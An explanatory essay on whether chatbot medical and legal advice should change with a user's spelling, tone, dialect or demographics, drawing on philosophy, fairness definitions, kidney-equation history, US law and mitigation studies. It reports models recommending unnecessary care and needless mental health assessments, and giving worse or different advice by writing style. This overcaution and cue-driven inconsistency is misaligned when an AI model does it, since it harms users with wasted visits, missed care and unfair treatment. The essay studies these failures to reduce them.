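Surveys have not settled whether stakes affect how people ordinarily use the word "know". Rose, Machery and colleagues gave 4,504 people in 15 countries high-stakes and low-stakes versions of a similar story about a bank's opening hours, and found no effect of stakes (*Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*). *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* reports that, across 17 populations, stakes made no difference when people judged someone whose evidence was fixed, but did when people judged how much evidence someone needed to collect. *The Stakes Effect* reports two experiments in which stakes had medium to large effects on whether people took back an earlier claim.

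#### What the dispute means for advice

Even Fantl and McGrath accept that having a lot at stake does not normally change how probable something is. Stanley (2005) defends the more radical view that a person who loses knowledge because the stakes rise also loses evidence, so the probability changes too. Fantl and McGrath object that a large bet on a die coming up six does not make a six less likely. Similarly, being far from a hospital does not make a clot more likely.

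In *Knowledge*, Brian Weatherson argues that whether someone knows something depends on the odds they face, not the stakes. For example, he knows what he had for breakfast but would not bet on it at a billion to one. This view is closer to the threshold rule because both depend on a ratio.

On most of these views, a chatbot should tell both patients with calf pain that the chance of a clot is 6%. The philosophers would disagree about whether it could tell only one of them "you don't have a clot". It can avoid the problem by giving the probability and the recommendation separately, and saying which detail of the patient's situation affected the recommendation.

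### Whether extra caution is harmless

If a model recommends a doctor more often to patients who write anxiously, the unnecessary visits count as a harm even if the worst result is a wasted afternoon. If unnecessary visits did no harm, C would be zero, the threshold would be 0%, and everyone with any symptom should see a doctor.

Suppose 1,000 anxious patients each have a 3% chance of a serious condition, and 30 of them have it. Let the harm of a missed case be H = 9 and the harm of an unnecessary visit be C = 1. If everyone stays at home, the total harm is 30 × 9, or 270. If everyone goes to the clinic, the 970 unnecessary visits cause a total harm of 970, more than three times as much. If H were 99, staying at home would cause a total harm of 2,970, and sending everyone to the clinic would be much better. The right advice therefore depends on H, and an anxious tone does not determine its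 value.

Visits also lead to tests. If all 1,000 patients had a test that was right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people, 27 of the 30 sick patients would test positive, but so would 97 of the 970 healthy ones. More than three quarters of the positive results would be false. Some of these healthy patients might have a further scan, or take a blood thinner they did not need and bleed because of it.

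Patients may also lose a day's pay or have to find childcare, and after repeated unnecessary visits, they may ignore a later warning that matters. When unnecessary visits fill a clinic, seriously ill patients wait longer. These harms would grow if many people followed the same chatbot, and physicians already judge that most tested models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do.

Advice that looks cautious can still harm the user. Models recommended mental health assessments to gay and transgender patients with back pain, but an assessment takes time, puts a suspicion of mental illness on the patient's record and may distract the doctor from the back pain. In law, hiring a lawyer over a $200 deposit could cost more than the deposit, and an eligible person advised not to apply for a benefit "to be safe" could lose months of income.

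Even when caution is justified, it shouldn't depend on irrelevant details about the user. Suppose a model sends anxious patients with a 3% risk to the clinic and tells calm patients with the same risk to stay at home. If H and C are the same for both groups, the same threshold is right for both, so one group is getting the wrong advice. The calm patients are missing care they should get if the threshold is 1%, and the anxious patients are making unnecessary visits if it is 10%.

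The best defence of treating some users more cautiously is that their messages may be harder to interpret. A message full of errors might leave it unclear whether the pain is in the calf or the chest, which can be a good reason to ask a question or recommend an examination. But it is the missing information that justifies the caution, so a user who writes without errors but doesn't say where the pain is should get the same advice.

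Another defence is that doctors have often overlooked illness in certain groups, so a model should compensate by being more careful with them. If a patient's earlier tests or diagnoses are unreliable for this reason, the probability of illness may be higher than it appears from the records, and the model should allow for that. It should do the same for any patient whose records are equally unreliable. Using a group average in place of evidence about the patient may also be unfair.

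A developer can test a cautious rule by applying it to every patient with the same risk and the same downsides to a clinic visit. If clinics could not handle everyone with a 3% risk, or if most of those patients would be worse off for going, then exclamation marks in a patient's message do not justify sending that patient to a clinic.

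## When different answers are unfair

Two patients have the same calf pain and the same chance of a blood clot. One writes neatly, the other makes several typing errors, and a model tells only the first to have the leg checked. At least one of them got the wrong advice, because the risk at which a leg should be checked is the same for both. Whether either was also treated unfairly is a separate question, since someone who treats everybody alike can still give bad advice.

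The argument that the difference is unfair has four premises:

1. Anyone who offers advice to the public owes similar advice to people whose cases are relevantly similar.
2. The typing errors make no relevant difference between the two cases.
3. The advice differs in a way that matters to the patients.
4. The typing errors caused the difference.

If all four are true, one patient didn't get something the provider owed them, only because of spelling. This is an unfair inconsistency, meaning a difference in advice that matters to relevantly similar users and that nobody could justify to them.

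### Do users have a claim to similar advice?

In this argument, the duty belongs to the company that runs the chatbot or the hospital that installs it, not to the software. A company that answers anyone's medical questions invites people to rely on the answers, and a good answer for one user takes nothing away from another. Both are reasons to reject the objection that a company owes users of a free service nothing in particular, just as someone who gives one neighbour a lift doesn't wrong the others.

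A harder objection to answer is that patients need good advice, not the same advice as somebody else. If two patients should both have a leg checked but a model tells one to stay at home, that patient's complaint would be just as strong if the other had never asked. Comparing their answers would then only be a way to detect the mistake. A model that told both to stay at home would treat them the same, but both would have reason to complain.

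In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome defines a claim as a duty owed to a particular person, as opposed to a general reason to do good. He argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so a doctor treats two patients with equal claims fairly by giving a drug to both or to neither. *Fairness Between Competing Claims* criticises this account for making fairness purely relative, so that it never requires anyone to satisfy the claims themselves. For medical advice, the dispute is mostly about whether to use the word "unfair", because withholding the drug from both patients breaks a duty to each of them either way.

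A difference between two patients' answers can matter even when both answers are acceptable. If physicians would accept a visit today or later in the week, neither patient has bad advice, but the one who has to wait can still object that the other doesn't have to. That complaint is fairly weak. In the test of ChatGPT Health, physicians would have accepted nearly all the borderline answers that changed in response to someone else's opinion, so few of those patients would have lost much.

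### Random variation and fair lotteries

Suppose, for every patient at a certain level of risk, a model recommends a medical visit in half of its runs. Two of these patients could send identical messages and get opposite advice. No cue caused the difference, so the argument above does not apply, but one of them may still be worse off for no reason.

Broome's account of lotteries seems to offer the provider a defence. When two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, drawing lots gives each the same chance of getting it, and Broome regards that chance as a partial substitute for the kidney. If one patient's claim is stronger, that patient should have a proportionally better chance. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood objected that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate, but Sharadin, in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, argues that their objection fails. Other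 critics think chances matter only for choosing between options whose outcomes are equally fair.

Random differences in advice usually can't be defended as a fair lottery, because lotteries are for goods that not everyone can have. A pharmacy with enough antibiotics for all its patients could not justify tossing a coin over each prescription by saying that the coin was fair. Advice is not scarce, but the appointments a model recommends can be. If a clinic has ten places for 20 equally ill patients, drawing lots may be the fairest way to fill them, but the clinic should do it openly and draw ten names. A model with no information about the number of places might send all 20 patients or none.

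Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein take a harsher view of random variation in *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical, and "bias" for an average error in one direction. They call it "occasion noise" when the same person judges the same case differently on different days. The equivalent in a language model is baseline variation. One of their examples is a US asylum system in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. They consider such a system unjust, even though applicants got their judge by chance and so all had the same prospects beforehand. If they are right, an arbitrary result can be unfair even when everyone had an equal chance.

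They also treat noise and bias as equally important for accuracy. For a numerical judgement,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. A model that overstates every patient's risk by three percentage points has a mean squared error of 9. So does a model that is right on average but whose estimates vary with a standard deviation of three points. The equation does not include who bears the errors, which is where random and group-based inconsistency differ.

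#### The same number of errors

Imagine 500 women and 500 men who all need to see a doctor. Model A wrongly tells 100 of them (10%), chosen at random, to stay at home. Model B also wrongly tells 100 people to stay at home, but all of them are women, so it fails 20% of the women and none of the men.

Over ten separate illnesses, every user of Model A can expect one wrong answer. With Model B, a woman can expect two and a man none, and this difference doesn't even out over time. Users of Model A can also reduce their risk by asking more than once. If its errors are independent, a patient who asks three times and follows the majority gets the wrong advice only 2.8% of the time. If Model B makes its errors in response to something in women's messages, women may get the same wrong answer however often they ask. Women may also face similar errors from doctors, and Model B's errors would add to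 those.

Random variation is therefore mainly a quality problem, although a provider that could easily reduce it and doesn't is failing its users. Group-based inconsistency is worse, even when the number of errors is the same. An effect of typing errors is closer to Model B, even though most studies don't compare people who misspell as a group, because a person who has dyslexia or writes in a second language makes these errors in every conversation.

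### When a cue is evidence of risk

The hardest objection is that the two patients may differ in relevant ways. Spelling is associated with education, and education with health. Some diseases are more common in one ethnic group than in another. If a cue changes the probability of illness even slightly, a model that ignored it would be ignoring evidence.

Economists call this kind of reasoning statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps gave a simple version in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), about an employer who has a job applicant's test score and knows the average of the applicant's group:

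estimate = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and rises with the test's reliability. An employer with an unreliable test relies heavily on the group average and may pass over a good applicant from a lower-scoring group without hostility towards that group.

The formula also shows that good information about the individual can stop the group average from changing the advice. Suppose that 8% of patients with calf pain in one group have a clot and 4% in another, and that the threshold for a visit is 5%. With only this information, a model should recommend a visit to a patient in the first group but not to one in the second. Suppose both patients then take a test that is 20 times as likely to be positive in people with a clot, and 20 times as likely to be negative in people without one. After a positive result, the probabilities are 63% and 45%, so both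 patients should go. After a negative result, they are 0.4% and 0.2%, so neither needs to go.

A chatbot can ask whether the leg is swollen or whether the patient has had surgery, even though it can't do a blood test. Asking takes ten seconds, so guessing from spelling or ethnicity is hard to defend, even if the guess is based on an accurate average.

The objection also depends on models using these cues accurately, and existing tests provide little evidence that they do. People with less education are less healthy on average, so a model that treated misspelling as evidence of risk should recommend more care of every kind. In Gourabathina and colleagues' 2025 study, typing errors led models to recommend more care in their advice about managing at home but not in their advice about visits. Clinical need also could not explain the extra mental health assessments in Omar and colleagues' study.

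#### Moral encroachment

Some philosophers argue that even accurate statistics about a group do not justify conclusions about an individual member. On this view, called moral encroachment, a belief that could wrong someone needs more evidence than one that could not. The view resembles the claim that knowledge depends on what is at stake, but here the stakes are moral and often fall on the person the belief is about.

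Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong a person. Basu discusses a waiter who knows that Black diners tip less on average and so expects a particular Black diner to tip badly. The diner seems to have a complaint even if the figures are right and the service is no worse.

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020) argues that the fault lies in accepting a generalisation's conclusion about a person as true. If most of the Salvadoreans at a school are janitors, it can be reasonable to think that a Salvadorean there is probably a janitor. But accepting this as true means no longer allowing for a mistake, and a mistake would do too much harm for that. The harm also accumulates, because many people rely on the same generalisation and the same exceptions suffer each time. This point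 applies well to a chatbot, because a million users of one model face the same generalisation, whereas a million patients of different doctors might not.

Bolinger's distinction would excuse a chatbot that reported only probabilities, but Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that judgements of probability can be at fault too. In her view, when we form an opinion about a person, we often ought to keep in mind that they may be an exception. Someone who does so cannot know from statistics alone that the person is even "probably" typical. By that standard, "this is probably anxiety" needs support from the patient's own symptoms, not just from how common anxiety is among similar people.

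Georgi Gardiner replies in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that the strength of evidence does not depend on morality. Gardiner argues that we can explain what is wrong with beliefs that judge a person by a group pattern without changing the standard of evidence, since people who hold them often misunderstand the pattern or fit it into a distorted picture of the group. Medicine raises another problem for moral encroachment. Doctors use age and family origin to estimate risk every day, and most patients would not want them to stop. Wrongly believing that a patient's risk is low can do as much harm as wrongly believing it is high, so a doctor who is required to have more evidence still doesn't know what to assume in the meantime.

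The two sides disagree less about advice than they seem to. Gardiner can agree that a model should ask the user before relying on a group average, because the user's answer is better evidence. Moss and Bolinger can agree that a model should send a high-risk patient to a doctor when there is no time to ask. They still disagree about cases where no further evidence is available and the group average alone would change the decision.

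#### Race in kidney tests

Kidney specialists have had to decide such a case. Laboratories usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying research had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

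The multiplier raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, which could delay their access to a transplant. US adults can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated function falls to 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). If the equation gave 18 for a white patient, it gave 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood result, so the Black patient could not yet start building up time. In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race, and in 2022 the national transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates for the waiting list.

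The change did not simply remove an error. Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed the new equation, compared both with directly measured kidney function:

| Equation | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2009, with the race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |

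The new equation underestimates Black patients' kidney function by about as much as the old one overestimated it, and it is less accurate for everyone else. The gap between the groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. An underestimate gets a patient to a specialist or onto the waiting list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to underdose or withhold a drug. A race-free equation that combines creatinine with a second blood marker, cystatin C, is more accurate than one that uses creatinine alone, and its errors differ less between racial groups.

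Race was therefore statistically relevant, so irrelevance was not a good reason to remove it. The better reason is that race was a crude substitute for something doctors could measure in the patient. It also gave no sensible answer for someone with one Black and one white parent. The revised premise about relevance should be that a cue cannot justify different advice if it carries no information, or if the provider could reasonably get better information about the individual.

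### Changing the wording but not the advice

A model can suit its wording to the reader without changing its advice, and *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of health conversations, rewards this. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading its 5,000 conversations, and one of its seven themes is whether a reply suits the user's expertise. The test also grades accuracy and completeness, so a model can't score well with simple but wrong replies. But it grades each conversation separately, so a nurse and a teenager could both get replies that score well even if only the nurse's gave a deadline for seeing a doctor.

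OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may adjust its tone and style to hints in a conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user's anxious tone could thus justify gentler wording but not a different account of the facts. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and says its models do not yet fully follow it.

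It is less clear how this rule applies to recommendations. "See a doctor today" and "see a doctor this week" may both be based on the same facts, so a model could change the urgency without stating anything false. The instruction to be objective arguably forbids this, but a rule about advice would do so more directly. The parts of an answer that should stay the same include what to do, how soon to do it, which warning signs to watch for, and how likely the serious explanations are.

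Wording and advice can be hard to separate. "You might want to have that looked at" and "get this checked today" could come from the same judgement, but more people will act on the second. Someone with limited English may miss the urgency that a fluent reader would understand from a polite hedge. A model may therefore have to write differently to each reader to give both the same advice. A test that scored only how similar the texts were would count that difference as a fault.

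A difference between answers can be fair when the user asked for it. For example, if a patient asks for a two-line answer, it is fair to leave out background, but the answer should still include the warning sign that means they need to go to hospital immediately.

### Whether the cue caused the difference

The patient complained that spelling affected the advice, and it did, even if nobody chose to penalise typing errors. A developer's lack of intent is a good reply to an accusation of malice, but it doesn't answer the patient's complaint.

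A better objection is that one patient can seldom show that the cue made a difference. Suppose a model recommends a visit in 60% of runs for neat messages and 50% for messages with errors, and that errors never make a visit more likely for anyone. Of every 100 patients who make errors, 50 are told to stay at home, but 40 of them would have been told the same without the errors. A patient who is told to stay at home after a badly typed message therefore has only a one in five chance of having got different advice because of the errors. The provider has treated the group as a whole worse, but 90 of the 100 patients got the advice they would have got with perfect spelling.

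The cause of a different answer also determines what the user can complain about. In Yang and colleagues' test, a harmless paraphrase changed DeepSeek-R1's answers almost as often as a change of gender did. A woman who got a different answer in that test could complain that the model was unstable, but could hardly claim that it had treated her differently because she was a woman. If an earlier chat about pets changed the advice, the argument still applies in full, because pets are as irrelevant to calf pain as spelling is. But the complaint wouldn't be about gender unless the chat's topic served as a proxy for it.

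### Two formal definitions

Computer scientists have tried to turn such complaints into conditions that a program can check. The best known is individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They require that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people x and y. M(x) is the set of probabilities that the model gives to each possible outcome for x, and D is the distance between two such sets. The distance d, from 0 to 1, measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. For yes-or-no advice, D is just the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

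The definition leaves open the choice of d, the measure of how similar two people are, and most of the ethical judgment lies in that choice. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who look very different but may have a similar risk of stroke. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that whoever sets the policy has to define the measure, which is not simple. Leaving out the protected attribute doesn't solve the problem. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that other details, such as a postcode, can stand in for ethnicity.

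Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid a measure of similarity by comparing each person with a hypothetical version of the same person in another group. Their condition is

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. Here A is the protected attribute, such as sex, X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ is the model's output. The arrow means that the researcher sets A to a chosen value in a causal model, a diagram of what affects what, and lets the consequences follow.

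*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that this assumes a person's other properties would stay the same if their race or gender were different. The objection is stronger against ordinary paired prompts, which change one word and keep the rest. Kusner and colleagues' condition allows features that the attribute affects to change too, and holds fixed only the background factors that it does not affect. But applying the condition requires knowing which features the attribute affects.

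#### A medical pair and a legal pair

If a woman and a man describe the same calf pain in the same words and nothing else separates them, d is 0, and both definitions require the model to be equally likely to recommend a visit to each. But the woman might add that she takes a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen, which makes clots more likely. Individual fairness then allows different advice if d counts the pill as a relevant difference. Counterfactual fairness may forbid it, because she would not be taking the pill if she were a man, so advice that depends on the pill depends indirectly on her sex. Later versions of counterfactual fairness let researchers exempt particular causal routes, but choosing those routes requires deciding what is relevant, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

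In the legal example, two tenants in the same city with identical leases ask whether the landlord can keep their deposit. One writes in African American Vernacular English and the other in standard American English. Individual fairness requires the same answer for both, provided that the similarity metric d depends only on the lease and the law. Counterfactual fairness for race also requires the same answer if the causal model treats dialect as partly an effect of race. But if the tenants differ only in how many typing errors they make, and the errors are unrelated to any protected attribute, counterfactual fairness does not require the same answer.

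| Case | The four-premise argument | Individual fairness | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors change the answer about the deposit | Unfair | Violated | Satisfied if the errors are unrelated to a protected attribute |
| The pill leads to a recommended visit | Fair | Satisfied if d counts the pill | Violated unless researchers exempt the pill |
| Identical messages get random answers | Does not apply | Satisfied | Satisfied |
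| Surgery two weeks ago makes no difference to the advice | Does not apply | Satisfied | Satisfied |

A model that tosses a coin for every patient satisfies both definitions, because they compare probabilities, not the answers people receive. A model that ignores a relevant difference between patients also satisfies both. Individual fairness limits how differently a model may treat two people but never requires it to treat them differently.

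Individual fairness also conflicts with the action threshold, where the best advice switches from "stay" to "go" between two almost identical patients. To satisfy individual fairness, a model would have to raise the probability of "go" gradually as risk increases. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the probability rises steadily from 0 at a risk of 5% to 1 at a risk of 15%. The model would then tell a patient with a 14% risk to stay at home in one run out of ten, whereas the threshold rule would always tell that patient to go. Errors close to the threshold do little harm, but the gradual rule also causes errors farther from it, where they do more.

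Neither definition guarantees equal results for groups. Dwork and colleagues show that individual fairness leads to equal average outcomes only if d meets certain conditions, roughly that the two groups contain similar people. If one group has more clots, a model can be individually fair and still recommend more visits for that group.

### US law on clinical decision tools

The main federal rule in the United States implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) forbids hospitals and other covered organisations to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool, automated or not, that they use to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, these organisations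 have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool.

The rule could cover a hospital that uses a chatbot to help decide how urgently patients need care. It generally would not cover a patient's own use of a public chatbot, unless the company behind the chatbot receives funding that makes it subject to the rule. The rule does not cover answers about rent or wages.

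Organisations have to look for tools like the old kidney equation, which had an explicit input for race. A chatbot that reads free-text messages may have no such input, but the general ban on discrimination still applies. Tone, spelling, income and housing are not on the list of protected characteristics. It is less clear whether dialect and second-language English are covered, because the rule defines national origin to include the "linguistic characteristics of a national origin group".

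In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule to the extent that they applied the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the health department cannot enforce those parts, but the rest of the rule remains in force. The court did not strike down the provision on decision tools, and sexual orientation remains in the text. The department therefore could not use the struck-down provisions against a hospital whose tool recommended needless mental health assessments for transgender patients because of their gender identity.

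A second change came on 23 July 2026, when HHS, the US health department, ended disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Under that form of liability, a policy could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. The Department of Justice (2025) had already amended its own Title VI regulations. The Section 1557 rule incorporates HHS's Title VI regulations, so the change probably narrows that rule too, but the announcement does not address decision tools.

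Most of the effects found in studies of language models are unintended, which makes them hard to challenge under a rule that requires intent. The health department will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. If a hospital's own paired tests showed that its chatbot sent Black patients to a doctor less often, and the hospital kept using it unchanged, investigators could consider those results.

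## Methods for keeping advice stable

If a chatbot's advice changes with patients' spelling or tone, a hospital can give the model new instructions, rewrite messages before the model answers them, or retrain the model. Any of these can make the advice more consistent without making it better. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which researchers trained a medical image model, MedGemma-4B, only to answer different wordings of a question alike, and it ended up giving the same answer to every question. Training it on correct answers as well prevented this.

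### One illness in three voices

Singh and colleagues had a Gemini model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices, then used the retellings to compare several remedies. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 63.5% on the clinician's version, 54.6% on the version told by a patient under financial strain, and 53.1% on the version told by a patient who talks about family and tradition. The patients' versions led to about 26% more wrong answers than the clinician's. Every model did worse on both patient versions, and the gap was no smaller in larger models.

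The retellings differ in length and detail as well as voice. The clinical versions are also in the third person, while the patients' versions are in the first, and the Gemini model wrote the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the others at 0.90. Without a neutral version of the same length and temperature, the study can't show how much of the gap comes from voice. Missing facts don't explain the whole gap, because it was still 6.8 points in 84 of the financial-strain retellings where the complete original case followed the patient's account.

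In the dementia case, Singh and colleagues think the models read the metaphor "phantoms or spirits" as a symptom, although the patient was denying hallucinations. The metaphor can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a patient under financial strain led just as many models, 8 of 11, to choose Lewy body dementia. That patient used no such metaphor, saying only "I ain't seeing things", and that version ended with the original case, which ruled out hallucinations in plain clinical terms.

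### Instructions, rewriting and data forms

The simplest remedy was to instruct the models to ignore patients' health literacy, their culture and how they describe their symptoms. The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step, with and without that instruction.

Two other remedies split the work into separate calls. The model first turned the patient's account into either a clinical case in prose or a form with fixed fields, such as symptoms, medications and test results. It then answered from this new version alone. The table gives average accuracy for 11 models. It leaves out Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, which could not reliably produce a usable rewrite or form.

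| Method | Clinical version | Patients' versions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Instruction and reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewriting as a clinical case | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The instruction narrowed the gap by 14%, or by 22% when combined with reasoning. On its own, it hardly changed accuracy on the patients' versions but lowered accuracy on the clinical ones by 1.3 points. This is levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The form halved the gap but levelled down much further, lowering accuracy by 3.2 points on the patients' versions and by 8.1 on the clinical ones.

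Rewriting also halved the gap, and it raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. Overall, it was 7.1 points more accurate than the form, which lost more of the facts. But accuracy on the patients' versions was 58.6% with both rewriting and step-by-step reasoning. Rewriting had the smaller gap because reasoning also improved the answers to clinical versions. For a developer who mainly wants patients to get correct answers, these results give no reason to prefer rewriting. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

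#### What a rewrite adds and leaves out

Rewriting a patient's account can introduce invented facts. About a third of the rewritten accounts gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and half of those ages were wrong by eight years or more. Between 19% and 29% of the rewritten accounts contained a vital sign, test result or dose that was not in the original. Each relevant invented fact lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

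Rewrites also lost facts, keeping 96% of those in the clinical versions but only 81% to 84% of those in the patients' versions. These losses accounted for most of the remaining gap. Rewriting corrected 57% of the answers that had been right for the clinical version and wrong for the patient's. It also turned 20% of the previously correct answers to patients' versions into wrong ones. A developer can catch some of these errors by checking every number in the rewrite against the original message.

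The prompt also told the models to leave out money worries, insurance and work pressures. That suits an exam question about a diagnosis. But a real patient's circumstances can affect what they should do, so the system needs that information again when it makes a recommendation.

#### Instructions to newer models

Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, told Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to ignore a patient's job, insurance and address. The only case tested was a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, symptoms that need urgent assessment in anyone. Without this instruction, Gemini recommended the emergency department in 75.1% of answers when the patient gave a postcode from a poor area and 63.7% when it was from a rich one. The instruction cut this gap from 11.4 points to 5.8, although the gap widened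 in one of the six pairs of postcodes.

When patients stated their insurance, job or housing outright, the instruction reduced the largest difference from 37 percentage points to zero in Claude and from 50 to 17 in Gemini. But it also included a rule to judge urgency by the worst plausible cause. That rule may have narrowed the gap by raising referrals for everyone, since two rates near 100% can't differ by much. More referrals would be an improvement in this case, but they would not show that the models had stopped responding to income.

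An instruction about fairness can also make answers worse. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) reports that adding one sentence about fairness led models to attribute demographic details to patients that the case did not mention. Across 47 models, a small share of these added details changed the answer to a wrong one.

### Asking a follow-up question

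If a message leaves out something important, a model can ask for it instead of guessing from the way the patient writes. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists possible diagnoses with their probabilities, drafts several questions and asks the one expected to reduce the uncertainty most. They tested it on 469 cases using Llama 3.3 70B, with another agent playing the patient.

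When the researchers hid every category of clinical information, the system was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered immediately. It was only 5.7 points more accurate than a model that asked questions without this selection method, so most of the gain came from asking questions. These figures probably overstate the benefit for someone at home, who can't supply a blood test or scan on request.

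*MedRoundsQA* (2026) varied how patients wrote in consultations of several turns, which Wong and colleagues had not done. It found that models made more accurate diagnoses when patients sounded more educated or more fluent, even though the clinical facts were the same. Accuracy barely improved when consultations went beyond a short interview. Follow-up questions can supply missing facts, but they don't stop a model from responding to the way a patient states them. The questions can also be biased. If a model asked calm patients about swelling and anxious ones about stress, it would collect different evidence from patients with the same leg problem.

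People seem to like being asked for context. In a Google experiment reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots and preferred the one that asked. But they rated helpfulness and relevance, not medical accuracy.

Clarifying questions may also make users less critical. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants agreed with 66% of erroneous responses when the model had asked them and 57% when it had not. They noticed 40% of the errors with questions and 50% without. With 180 responses in each condition, these differences could be due to chance.

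### Combining answers to several wordings

Another method is to reword a question several times and combine the answers. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025), a model answers each paraphrase, shortens the answers and then chooses the best one. A simpler version takes a majority vote of the answers.

Voting reduces random variation, but it can increase the effect of a cue. Suppose a model recommends a visit in 60% of runs for a neat message and 45% for one with typing errors. If the software takes the majority of nine independent answers, these rates become 73% and 38%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 35. Voting narrows the gap only when both rates are far above 50% or both are far below it. For example, rates of 90% and 75% become almost 100% and about 95%.

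Paraphrases that correct the spelling could remove the cue before the vote. The rewriting would then solve the problem, with the same risk of inventing or losing facts.

### Training for consistent answers

In consistency training, a developer records a model's answer to a prompt without a cue, then trains the model to give the same answer when the cue is present. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Gemma models less likely to agree with a user's wrong suggestion, without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test. If the answer without the cue is wrong, however, the training makes the model give that wrong answer more reliably.

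Training a model to resist wrong suggestions can also make it resist correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four training methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This matters little for typing errors, which a model should ignore anyway. But a model trained this way to resist a friend's false reassurance might also ignore a parent who has correctly noticed that a child is getting worse.

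The effect of the training also depended on where the cue appeared. The researchers had always placed it before the question. In one comparison with Llama, a method removed 82% of the influence of wrong suggestions placed before the answer options but only 17% of the influence of those placed after them. A patient may mention a job or a friend's opinion anywhere in a message, so training examples need to include cues in different positions.

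Ordinary training can itself make a model answer groups differently. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B more helpful but widened the differences between its answers to prompts that varied only in race or gender. One cause was that the reward model, which scores answers during training, gave higher scores to answers tailored to the group named in the prompt, even when race or gender was irrelevant to the request.

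The best remedy tested was to compare the scores of answers written for a woman and a man under the same prompt, after swapping the gendered words. This slowed the growth of the differences but did not prevent it. Training the model to use similar wording for both groups worked well on multiple-choice tests but not in open answers. When two users asked how to save money, the model referred only the Black user to Black-led banks, charities and churches.

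### Separating the facts from the delivery

Several of these methods could fit together in a two-stage answer, in which the model settles the facts and the advice before it adapts the reply to the user. Suppose someone writes, with many typing errors and exclamation marks, that their calf hurts, that they are terrified and that they live alone, four hours from a hospital. The stages could work like this:

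1. The model lists the relevant facts and asks about missing ones, such as swelling or recent surgery. From these facts alone, it estimates the chance of a blood clot and how confident it is. It then uses the journey to hospital to choose a recommendation, but not to change the estimate.
2. With the original message in view again, the model writes the reply. It can use short sentences and acknowledge the fear, but it keeps the same probability, recommendation, deadline and warning signs.

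The model detects the user's fear without changing its claims about the blood clot. However, fear that might be a symptom, such as a sudden feeling of doom, belongs in the list of facts.

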